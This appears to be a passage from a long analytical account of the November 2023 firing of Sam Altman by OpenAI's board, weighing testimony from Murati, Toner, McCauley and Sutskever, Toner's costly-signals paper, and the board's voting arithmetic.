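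Murati eventually spoke to directors. Isaac (2024) reported in the New York Times in March 2024 that she had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing. Murati denied this that evening in a note on OpenAI's internal Slack. She said that individual directors had come to her for feedback, and that Altman already knew all the feedback she gave them.

An executive who goes to the board about her boss usually hopes it will act, while one who answers a director's questions may only be doing her job. Murati wrote her note while still working for Altman, so she had a strong incentive to say she had only answered questions. The 2022 list supports her claim that she had already raised some of her complaints with him, but it cannot show that he knew everything she told the directors a year later.

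*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives Murati a more active role. According to its summary of Hagey's book excerpt, she told directors about her doubts, and she, Toner and Sutskever then began documenting Altman's actions. Her screenshots later became a main source for the Sutskever memo. Because she kept supplying documents, she may have wanted to do more than answer a few questions honestly, though the directors might have asked her for proof.

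Murati said under oath that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Reuters (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). Such a habit would be hard for a part-time director to spot because each listener hears a consistent story, but senior executives could discover it by comparing what each of them had been told.

Reuters reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos to Musk. Reuters is more likely to be right, because Murati had used the word "chaos" about Altman's management in 2022, and Musk had left the board in early 2018, the year she joined OpenAI.

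Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever said had added materially to the board's concerns that Altman was deceitful, resisted oversight and manipulated its processes. The independent directors already had grievances, including over the GPT-4 approvals and the Startup Fund. The executives' accounts suggested that Altman treated his staff in much the same way.

### GPT-4 Turbo

The best-documented example is about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced at its November 2023 developer conference. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that the model did not need approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) before its release.

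Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. She said there was "misalignment" between his account and Altman's, which "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB anyway. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that when a lawyer then asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No".

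Kwon's account is known mainly through other people. Zvi, summarising Hagey, wrote that OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him. That agrees with Murati's testimony but may not independently confirm it, because Hagey may have got the story from Murati or from the screenshots she supplied.

In McCauley's deposition, Musk's lawyer asked her about a series of incidents that had led the board to fire Altman, including his "misrepresentation" of the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. She agreed, adding that "we saw screenshots to that effect". The directors therefore had some written evidence of the episode before they acted, rather than only Murati's word. Screenshots could show what Altman wrote to Murati and what Kwon wrote back, but could not rule out an earlier conversation in which Kwon said something that Altman misunderstood.

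A misunderstanding is quite possible. Lawyers often give qualified answers, and "you could argue that this doesn't need a review" can turn into "legal says it doesn't need a review" when a busy person repeats it. GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of a model OpenAI had already released, so skipping the panel was not absurd. Zvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, called that decision "not crazy" and objected only to the false claim about the lawyer.

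The episode did no direct harm, because Murati sent the model for review. Altman also made the statement to an employee, whereas the directors' public complaint was about his candour with the board. On its own, the episode would be weak grounds for dismissal.

It probably counted for more because Altman had incorrectly reported on the GPT-4 approvals the previous winter. Both times, he said that someone responsible for caution had no objection, and a colleague who checked got a different answer. Both errors favoured releasing products sooner, but haste could explain that as well as dishonesty could, since people in a hurry tend to hear the answer that lets them continue.

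### The reports of psychological abuse

In December 2023 The Washington Post reported that complaints from senior employees had been a key factor in the board's decision to fire Altman. According to The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster*, the Post cited two anonymous people with knowledge of the situation, who said that multiple senior employees had complained of "psychological abuse" by Altman.

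The two people were the newspaper's sources, and The Daily Beast's summary does not identify them as the employees who complained. "Multiple" complainants could mean two, and Windows Central's *An ex-OpenAI board member says reports of psychological abuse* (2024) reports that two executives had told the board about psychological abuse and a "toxic atmosphere". That article drew on former directors who had spoken publicly by then. If the Post's sources were close to the same directors, the two reports amount to one account of a few conversations.

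Dario and Daniela Amodei had also described Altman's conduct as psychological abuse before these conversations took place, according to Fortune (2025). Different people may have had similar experiences of him several years apart, or later complainants may have borrowed a striking phrase that had circulated among former colleagues. The Amodeis' account warrants some caution because they went on to run Anthropic.

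Murati's testimony confirms several of the complaints, as the table shows. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces notes that Isaac posted during the trial, which mention a "very long pause" before one answer.

| Complaint about Altman | Murati's answer under oath |
|---|---|
| He was not candid with her by autumn 2023 | He was "not always" candid, she said after the pause |
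| He undermined her as chief technology officer | Yes |
| He pitted executives against one another | Yes |
| He misreported the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | She did not think he had told the truth |
| He psychologically abused senior staff | No answer in the trial reports cited here |

If a boss undermines employees and sets them against their colleagues for long enough, some people would call it abuse and others would call it ordinary bad management. The published reports of the complaints give almost no detail of what Altman said or did, when, or to whom, so readers cannot judge whether "abuse" was a fair description. It is reasonable to believe that at least two executives complained in very strong terms, but the trial did not establish that abuse occurred.

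### Why they did not speak openly

Toner gave one explanation in 2024, while describing why so many employees had backed Altman's return. Quartz reported her as saying that people had underestimated "how scared people are to go against Sam". She said employees had seen him retaliate against them and others for earlier criticism, and feared what might happen to them.

Toner named no victim and described no specific act of retaliation in the remarks Quartz quotes. She had also just lost a public fight with Altman, and it was more comforting to attribute the staff's loyalty to fear than to affection or self-interest. Hagey's account of the meetings with human resources is the most specific evidence that criticising Altman had consequences, though it falls well short of showing that he punished anyone.

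OpenAI did have ways to hurt its critics. Zvi notes that it used secret agreements to stop people from speaking out, threatening to take away their equity if they did. For many employees that equity was worth more than their salary, and the share sale planned for autumn 2023 would have let them sell some of it. The agreements, which became public only in 2024, are better evidence of how OpenAI treated departing employees than of how Altman treated those who stayed.

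Murati had reason to prefer a private conversation even if she did not fear a vendetta. Altman decided what she worked on and whom she managed, and if he learned that she had criticised him to directors and then kept his job, she would have had to go on working for him. A complaint to all six directors would have reached him immediately, because he was one of them.

The directors could not put Murati's examples to Altman without giving him a good idea of where they had come from, so they made up their minds about them without hearing his answers. Confidentiality later made it just as hard to defend the firing in public. Reece (2025) quotes a passage from Hagey's book in which the board "felt they couldn't divulge" that Murati had supplied some of its most detailed evidence.

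### The case for Altman

Murati has never withdrawn her criticisms of Altman, but she testified that they were "completely management related". She said she was asking him to "lead, and lead with clarity", and not to undermine her ability to do her job. She also said she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

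She repeated her criticism of the decision on 4 June 2026, in what The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) called her first major media appearance since leaving OpenAI. A Chinese summary of the Bloomberg interview, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), reports that she believes the company would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly after the firing. By then she was running a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and no longer depended on Altman. That makes her support for his return more credible, although she also had her own conduct to defend.

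Other executives sided with Altman much more clearly. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman resigned within hours of the announcement, apparently in solidarity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, soon exchanged messages with Altman and Satya Nadella about what it would cost to buy out employees' shares if Microsoft hired most of the staff. Murati's own name came first on a letter from more than 750 employees threatening to leave.

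These reactions show that many people who worked with Altman preferred him to the alternative, which by then was a company that might collapse. They are weaker evidence about whether the complaints were true, because few of the 750 dealt with him regularly, and those who did could have found him exasperating and still wanted him back.

Altman's behaviour may also have come from avoiding conflict rather than from deceit. A manager who dislikes confrontation may agree with whoever is in the room, let a co-founder appeal over a colleague's head, and mention his doubts about a team to everyone except the person running it. Murati's 2022 list fits that description well. Her colleagues would still have received contradictory promises, and might reasonably have stopped caring whether he meant to mislead them. The motive still matters, because a chief executive who avoids conflict can improve with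 coaching or a stronger deputy, while one who lies deliberately probably has to go.

### Feedback or a request for removal

Nothing in Murati's reported testimony suggests that she asked the directors to fire Altman. Her written requests in 2022 were about meetings, reviews and proper channels. The directors could have responded to the same complaints in 2023 by having Brockman report to someone else, giving Murati regular access to the board, or warning Altman. Her position at the trial was close to the conclusion of the WilmerHale investigation. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that the investigation found a breakdown in trust but nothing that required Altman's removal.

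Murati appears to have gone further in private. Fortune cites an Atlantic article by Karen Hao reporting that she told staff she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". In her 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, Toner said that two executives, whom she did not name, had told the board in October 2023 that Altman was not the right person to lead the company to AGI and that they did not believe he could change. She said they had since tried to play down these conversations.

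If Murati was one of the two, her later description of the complaints as purely about management is incomplete. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can doubt that somebody should be in charge of AGI because he manages people badly. But if a senior executive tells a director that the chief executive is wrong for the job and will not improve, the director could reasonably think the executive wants him replaced.

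Toner thought Murati bore some responsibility for the outcome. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also testified that Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with directors had contributed to the firing.

Most likely, Murati wanted the directors to know how bad things were and had not decided what they should do about it. That is common for an unhappy deputy, and defensible, because deciding whether to fire the chief executive was the board's job. But the directors needed to know whether she would stand by her criticisms in front of the staff if they acted on them. They appear to have assumed she would support them. According to Hagey, they were counting on her to calm the employees while they looked for a new chief executive.

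## The dispute over Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023, around the time Murati and Sutskever were complaining to directors about Altman, Helen Toner published a policy paper with two co-authors. A short passage in it compared OpenAI unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic. Altman told Toner that she had harmed the company, and he tried to get her off the board. Other directors came to believe that he had misquoted one of them in the attempt. If Toner had left, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining seats.

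### The argument of *Decoding Intentions*

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner wrote *Decoding Intentions* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University research centre where Toner worked. The paper examines how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. If a government promises to keep humans in control of its weapons, for example, a rival has little reason to believe it, because a lying government would make the same promise.

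Their answer was costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will lose political standing, reputation or money if they back down or fail to keep their word. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a safety test it has promised to run. If breaking the promise would cost it only $5 million in lost business, outsiders have little reason to trust it. If it would cost $100 million, even an unscrupulous company would run the test, so outsiders can believe the promise without knowing the company's motives.

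Imbrie, Daniels and Toner described four kinds of costly signal, which differ mainly in when the sender pays.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | Promising publicly to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | In the future | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips |
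| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset the cost over time | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

They applied the idea to AI companies because private companies produced much of the innovation in AI, and a company's interests could differ from those of its home country. An official judging whether a laboratory takes safety seriously has much the same problem as one judging a foreign army, since the laboratory has good reason to sound responsible whether or not it does.

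The companies were the last of three case studies, after military AI and governments' promotion of "democratic AI", meaning AI designed to respect human rights and privacy. One lesson in CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* is that "not all signals are intentional", and OpenAI was an example.

### The passage on OpenAI and Anthropic

The case study on companies discussed two attempts by AI laboratories to show that they were developing AI responsibly. In one, OpenAI published a system card, a document about a model's risks and safety testing, when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers interested in those risks had received the card well, but that it seemed "less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety".

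They blamed OpenAI's other actions, above all the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. They acknowledged that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous research preview and that the company's customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5. This was presumably why OpenAI saw no need for such detailed safety testing. But ChatGPT's success had alarmed other technology companies, which tried to speed up or get around their safety and ethics reviews. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" for releasing products faster.

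Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also listed other criticisms of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of the people who labelled its data, and "jailbreaks", tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions.

Their other example was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. They classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic was giving up future revenue that it did not expect to win back through larger market share. They wrote that by waiting, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have caused.

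The criticism of OpenAI was milder than this phrase suggests out of context. In this passage, "Decoding Intentions" attributed the corner-cutting to OpenAI's competitors and did not accuse OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT recklessly. Still, anyone who read the two examples together would have concluded that Anthropic had behaved better.

The paper also treated Anthropic rather generously. A delay works as a signal only if outsiders know that the product was ready, and a company may hold back a chatbot for ordinary commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. By the paper's own logic, readers should have wanted evidence that Anthropic had given up real money.

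The discussion of OpenAI and Anthropic took up a small part of the paper. Neither CSET's executive summary nor its one-page version names either company. Both offer advice to policymakers, such as practising the use of costly signals in tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises.

### From the paper to the campaign against Toner

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper after it came out. The Wall Street Journal reported soon after the firing that he had confronted her and said she had harmed the company. The New York Times obtained an email in which he wrote that he and Toner did not seem to be "on the same page on the damage of all this", according to Futurism. He seems to be describing a conversation they had already had. He added, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

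Altman was particularly worried about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Futurism reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI over a data breach that had exposed users' personal information, and that Altman thought the paper put the company at risk during the investigation.

Toner defended herself at first. The Journal reported that she later told the board she wished she had phrased things better, and explained that she had been writing for academics and had not expected a wider audience. Some OpenAI executives replied that everything about the company ended up in the press. The New Yorker reported in December 2023 that she had apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might see the paper. In these accounts, she did not withdraw its argument.

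Toner's explanation about the paper's audience is only partly convincing. CSET's executive summary opens with the question of how policymakers can reveal and assess intentions, so its intended readers included the kind of people who regulate OpenAI. She may well have been right that few of them would read as far as the third case study.

Altman then began approaching other directors one at a time about replacing Toner, according to The New Yorker. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* places this effort in the weeks before his own dismissal, and Toner has dated it to late October. Sutskever, one of the directors he approached, testified in 2025 that the two had discussed asking her to leave and that he had expressed support "at least at one point."

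On 15 November, two days before OpenAI announced Altman's firing, executives including Sutskever discussed on Slack their worry that the press was portraying OpenAI's leaders as effective altruists, the Journal reported. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and pays particular attention to the dangers of AI. It had a poor reputation at the time because a jury had just convicted its most famous follower, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. One senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence" from the movement.

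Some of these worries were about Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes. Metz and colleagues had reported that executives discussed whether to remove her. So by mid-November, the people who wanted Toner gone objected to both her paper and her associations. The objection to her associations had nothing to do with the FTC and would have applied even if she had published nothing.

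### What Altman allegedly said about McCauley

Time reported in December 2023, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Altman had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately. Trial coverage by Robertson and colleagues, apparently of Toner's deposition, was more specific. It reported that Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, and that this director said "she'd never said it". McCauley was the only other woman on the board that autumn, so she must be the director who denied it.

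In a 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, Toner said that after the paper came out Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. The episode is her clearest example of a broader charge she made in the same interview, that Altman was "in some cases outright lying to the board" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

Toner was not part of the conversation between Altman and Sutskever, so her account of it is second-hand. McCauley knew what she had said about Toner, but not what Altman told Sutskever. Sutskever is therefore the most important witness, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked what he and Altman had discussed about Toner's future, he said he did not remember the specifics. Nobody seriously disputes that Altman was trying to remove Toner, but there is weaker evidence for exactly what he claimed McCauley had said.

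Altman may also have exaggerated something McCauley really said. If she had told him the paper was unwise, he could have taken this as agreement that Toner should go, particularly if he wanted to hear it. A deliberate lie would have been risky on a board of six, because Sutskever could have exposed it by phoning McCauley. According to The New Yorker, the directors did compare accounts, and some concluded that Altman had wrongly presented them as supporting Toner's removal.

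That report involves more than one director, which makes a single misunderstanding less likely. A person familiar with the board's discussions told the magazine that Altman would "play them off against each other by lying about what other people thought". Murati described something similar among the executives. But directors who had heard her complaints would have been more likely to interpret an ambiguous remark as a lie.

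Altman has conceded that he handled the matter badly, but not that he lied. A person familiar with his views told The New Yorker that he admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied manipulating the board. In March 2024, after the WilmerHale investigation, he publicly apologised for how he had treated a former director who he believed was harming OpenAI. Robertson and colleagues reported that he said at the trial, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board. In the testimony they described, he did not address McCauley's denial.

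Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, wrote in 2024 that they did not accept Toner's and McCauley's claims about OpenAI. They had overseen the investigation and so had seen evidence that is not public. But they rejected the claims in general terms, so their statement does not establish what Altman told Sutskever in a particular conversation.

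### Should a director have published it?

A director of a nonprofit owes it a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests ahead of her own and those of other organisations. Altman's complaint about the paper fits this duty quite well. Readers give a director's criticism extra weight because they assume she has inside knowledge, and a regulator could quote it against the company. Unlike other critics, Toner could also raise her concerns at a board meeting and vote on what to do about them. Few company boards would be happy to see a director praise a direct competitor in print.

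Sutskever agreed with this criticism. He testified that he had found the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He later signed the document removing Altman, so he was unlikely to be defending Altman out of loyalty. But he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He remembered that the paper praised Anthropic but not what it criticized OpenAI for, so his testimony is little help in judging whether the paper's criticism was fair.

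The best argument for Toner is that her duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its commercial interests. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, told the jury that directors must serve a nonprofit with care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, Local News Matters reported. OpenAI's mission was for AGI to benefit everyone. If ChatGPT had pushed Google and others to weaken their safety reviews, it had harmed that mission even though it was good for OpenAI's sales, and a director could reasonably want policymakers to understand this.

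Toner was also an established researcher writing in her own field. OpenAI knew this when it elected her to its board, and Altman had praised her emphasis on safety. A study of how AI companies signal their intentions could hardly have ignored the company that made ChatGPT. If she could mention OpenAI only to praise it, readers would have had little reason to trust her work, and her expertise would have been less useful to the board.

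However, appealing to the mission does not make every public criticism acceptable. A director might be right about the race between companies and still do more good by persuading Altman in private. Toner could also have left the company case study to her co-authors. This would have limited her freedom as a scholar somewhat, but she would not have appeared to be judging her own organisation against a competitor.

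Publishing the passage was probably a misjudgement, and Toner came close to admitting it, but it was a poor reason to remove her. Most of what the passage said about OpenAI was already public, and the board could have addressed the risk by agreeing on a rule for directors' outside writing, such as requiring advance notice to the company. Altman would have had a stronger case for removal if she had revealed confidential information or refused to follow such a rule.

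### The votes needed to remove her

If the removal rule in the 2016 bylaws still applied, removing Toner by written consent required four of the six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three votes, so they needed D'Angelo or McCauley. A meeting of all six would not have helped, because a 3–3 tie would have left Toner on the board.

Under the same bylaws, Toner could vote on her own removal. If the bylaws had barred her from voting and left her out of the count, three votes out of five would have been enough, and the employee directors could have removed her by themselves.

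McCauley's opinion of Toner therefore mattered a lot, because she was one of only two people who could have supplied the fourth vote. If she had in fact wanted Toner to leave, Altman would have needed only to keep Brockman and Sutskever on his side. Sutskever would have had less reason to resist a removal that seemed inevitable, and Toner might have resigned rather than wait for her colleagues to expel her.

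Even if D'Angelo and McCauley disliked the paper, they had a strong reason not to vote Toner out. If either of them had done so, the independent directors would have lost their ability to block the other side. A cautious director who thought she should leave would have insisted on electing an acceptable replacement first. Toner's resignation was the more realistic option for Altman because it required no vote.

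The table shows what her departure would have changed if nobody replaced her.

| Board | Votes for a majority | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | Sutskever and the independent directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six directors | 4 | 3, one short | 4, enough |
| Five directors, without Toner | 3 | 3, enough | 3, enough |

With Sutskever's support, Altman could then have quickly made his control permanent, after which he would no longer have needed Sutskever. The three employee directors could have signed one document removing D'Angelo and McCauley, which would have left a board of three with Altman and Brockman as the majority. Or they could have elected two of Altman's allies, who with Altman and Brockman would have held four of seven votes.

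But if Toner had left, D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever would still have been a majority of the five remaining directors and could have removed Altman. Her departure would have protected him only if Sutskever was on his side.

### Was the paper a pretext?

Gwern argued that Altman could have built a permanent board majority by replacing Toner, and that control of the board was his only motive for complaining about her paper. In the passage that Willison (2023) quoted, Gwern described the complaint as "the pretext of an inoffensive page in a paper no one read".

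The vote count supports the theory's claim about consequences. It also helps explain why Altman could have thought the plan would work, since Sutskever had told him at least once that he supported removing Toner. Altman did not know that Sutskever had been considering replacing him as chief executive.

Altman's attempt to get D'Angelo off the board in April 2023 is probably the best evidence about his motives for trying to remove Toner. She was the second independent director he had tried to remove in about six months, each time for a reason that was at least arguable. A single attempt could easily have been about the stated reason, but after two it is fair to suspect that Altman wanted fewer independent directors. He may also just have found these two difficult to work with.

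The Slack discussion also weakens the idea that the paper was the only problem. If executives wanted to distance OpenAI from effective altruism, they could have told the board openly and proposed a new director with expertise in AI safety but no ties to the movement. That would have addressed OpenAI's image problem without shifting the balance of votes. Gwern reasonably asked why Altman had not done this. But the published reports of the discussion do not show that Altman wrote the messages, or that he shared every motive of the executives who did.

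There are several reasons to doubt the theory. The FTC was investigating OpenAI, and a chief executive could sincerely object to a director criticising the company during the investigation. Sutskever, who had no wish to strengthen Altman's position, also thought the paper inappropriate, so Altman did not have to invent the complaint. Altman had also passed up easier chances to fill the board with allies earlier in the year, when it had more members who might have supported him.

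Gwern was also guessing from press reports, and at least one guess was wrong. He thought the Slack messages of 15 November had turned Sutskever against Altman by revealing the true reason for the campaign against Toner, but Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

Altman was most likely genuinely angry about the paper, and he probably also saw that the board would be easier to deal with without Toner. People often pursue a grievance harder when winning would help them in other ways. The evidence does not show that he had planned the later appointments, the part of Gwern's theory that would make the paper a mere pretext.

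The independent directors had reason to be alarmed whatever Altman's motive. If Toner left and Sutskever sided with Altman, they would lose their power to block anything. They also had to decide how to respond to a chief executive who, they believed, was misreporting one director's views to another. A board can correct a false statement about a product by asking for documents, as Toner had done with the GPT-4 approvals, but if the directors could not trust what they heard about one another, even choosing Toner's replacement would have been difficult.

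The dispute nevertheless played a smaller part in the firing than early headlines suggested. Toner said in 2024 that the press had "way overplayed" the paper, and that the directors were already talking "pretty seriously" in late October 2023 about whether to fire Altman. Time's sources said the dispute did not prompt the decision but was one of several incidents that convinced the four directors they could not trust him. At the trial, Robertson and colleagues described the Startup Fund as the main reason for the firing and the paper as "some drama" alongside it.

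Toner had a personal interest in whether Altman stayed, because he was trying to remove her from the board while she was considering whether to fire him. The bylaws did not bar her from voting on his removal. A critic could reasonably say that by November she could not judge him fairly. But she had questioned his statements about GPT-4 the previous winter, long before their dispute over the paper, and her vote could not remove him without Sutskever's.

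## How Ilya Sutskever's position changed

Sutskever cast the fourth vote against Altman. Until the autumn of 2023, the independent directors had little reason to count on his support, since he was a co-founder who worked with Altman every day. He later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he showed little sign of it in public.

### What people could see in 2023

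Musk played a big part in persuading Sutskever to join OpenAI as its chief scientist in 2015, according to Fortune (2023). When Musk tried to take control of OpenAI two years later, Sutskever and Brockman refused. Zilis wrote in an email at the time that the two were "holding firm", Robertson and colleagues reported. Musk left, and Altman became chief executive. Sutskever was close to Brockman and officiated at his wedding at OpenAI's office in 2019.

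In his public appearances in 2023, Sutskever seemed loyal to the company. In March he told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years, because very powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away. A photograph in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) shows him appearing with Altman at Tel Aviv University on 5 June.

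In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which Sutskever led with another researcher, Jan Leike. They had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. In late October, MIT Technology Review published an interview in which Sutskever said his priority was now to stop a superintelligence from going rogue, rather than to build the next GPT.

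Sutskever's new job working on the long-term dangers of AI took him away from OpenAI's main research, where Jakub Pachocki was becoming more important. Pachocki had led the development of GPT-4, and he replaced Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024. An outsider would probably have concluded that Sutskever had chosen the new job, with Altman's support.

Accounts of a conflict appeared only after the firing. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had reduced Sutskever's responsibilities in October 2023, and that he had then appealed to the board and won over some directors, including Toner. In December, The New York Times reported that Sutskever was upset about Pachocki's promotion and had told directors he might quit. His lawyer denied that he had threatened to leave. Both reports relied on anonymous sources.

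None of this was public when the board announced the firing, so people guessed at Sutskever's reasons. Musk wanted to know what had scared him "enough to want to fire" Altman, and many others assumed he had seen a frightening result in the laboratory. In later sworn testimony, Sutskever talked about how Altman treated his executives.

### A year of waiting

When lawyers questioned Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal. He said "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not been feasible, but that he had been considering it for "at least a year". If that is right, he was considering it by November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost a year before Toner's paper.

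Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), which covered Sutskever's appearance at the trial on 11 May 2026, says he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. Bloomberg Government reported only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. In his deposition, he said he collected the supporting screenshots after the independent directors asked for them, and he had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley before that autumn. The Reuters account probably confuses the long time he seems to have spent considering Altman's removal with the much shorter time he spent documenting the case for it.

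Accounts of what he discussed with Murati also differ. Reuters reported that he had talked with her about removing Altman "for a long time". According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*, the two had talked for a long time about Altman's leadership and then discussed removing him. Murati swore that she wanted Altman to stay, which is hard to believe if Reuters is right. Under CTech's account, she may have complained about Altman for months before Sutskever suggested a remedy she did not want.

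Sutskever's messages from 2022 don't show him preparing to act against Altman. That October, according to Heath, he told Altman and Brockman that he felt "betrayed" by Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded Inflection while assuring him that he could not possibly object. By his own later account, Sutskever was already considering Altman's removal by then or began to within weeks. He may have hidden his doubts well, or he may have misremembered when they began, since people who have done something drastic often come to believe that they thought about it for longer than they did.

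However, he had doubted Altman long before that. In September 2017, during the argument over who would control OpenAI, he emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. In the email, which became public through the lawsuit, he told Altman that they had not been able to "fully trust your judgements" and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. He worked with Altman for six more years, so the doubts were evidently not enough to make him act.

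Sutskever was waiting for a board less friendly to Altman, which explains why he did nothing in 2022 but not why he still hadn't acted in the summer of 2023, when he and the independent directors already had enough votes to remove Altman. He may not have known they had the votes. He saw Toner and McCauley mainly at board meetings, and if he had confided in either of them and misjudged her, Altman might have heard about it the same day.

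Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, summarising Keach Hagey's book, says Sutskever waited "years" for a chance to act against Altman and saw one in the trouble over the OpenAI Startup Fund. This is plausible, because the independent directors had by then found a problem themselves and would have been more willing to believe him. The reported cut in his responsibilities came at about the same time and gave him a personal reason to stop waiting. So his opinion of Altman probably worsened over the years, but the main change in the autumn of 2023 was that he became more willing to act on it.

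### From a conversation to a memo

Fortune (2026) reported that Toner testified the firing began when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns about Altman. According to Futurism's summary, he revealed his concerns to her only after she had heard about Murati's. Both accounts can be true if he was cautious when he first contacted Toner and spoke more freely once he knew she had heard similar concerns from someone else.

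Sutskever later talked to all three independent directors. He told them that Altman lied and set executives against one another, and they were concerned. Then one of them, "most likely" D'Angelo, asked him whether he had screenshots. Sutskever could not remember the exact words, and said the three directors might have asked together.

The directors therefore knew roughly what the memo would contain before they received it. They were sensible to ask for screenshots, because otherwise they had only the word of two unhappy executives. But they asked Sutskever, who was making the accusations, to gather the evidence, and he naturally collected material that supported what he had already told them.

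On the first page of the 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. He organised the rest by type of misconduct and by episode, with headings such as "Pitting People Against Each Other" and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Under these headings he described what had happened, pasted in screenshots and sometimes named colleagues the directors might want to talk to. He later told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that the action he had thought appropriate was "Termination".

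Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He thought he had probably shown the final version to Murati, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it.

Sutskever's fear was reasonable, since Altman was a skilled negotiator with many allies and had a vote on the board. But it kept Altman, and anyone who might have told him about the memo, from pointing out mistakes in it.

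Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman, about which far less is known. At the deposition, Molo complained that he had not received a copy, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had never asked for one. The memo may have influenced the directors' decision to remove Brockman from the board along with Altman, but Sutskever's testimony does not reveal what he accused Brockman of.

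### What Sutskever knew first-hand

Sutskever testified that most of the memo's screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. Eddy went through the memo section by section, asking him where each claim came from. The page numbers in the table follow from the exhibit numbers she read out.

| Subject | Page of the memo | Sutskever's source |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run | 2 | Murati, repeating what Brad Lightcap had told her |
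| Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe | 2 | Murati |
| Altman's statement about legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | 4 | Murati and her screenshots |
| Altman setting Daniela Amodei against Murati | 14 | Murati |
| Dario Amodei's dispute with Brockman and Sutskever | 14 | Partly his own experience |
| Altman's dealings with Pachocki and Sutskever | From 21 | Largely his own experience |
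| Altman's response to Murati's feedback | From 37 | Murati; he did not speak to the head of human resources, who attended the meetings |
| Text messages between Altman and Brockman | 43 | He thought Murati |

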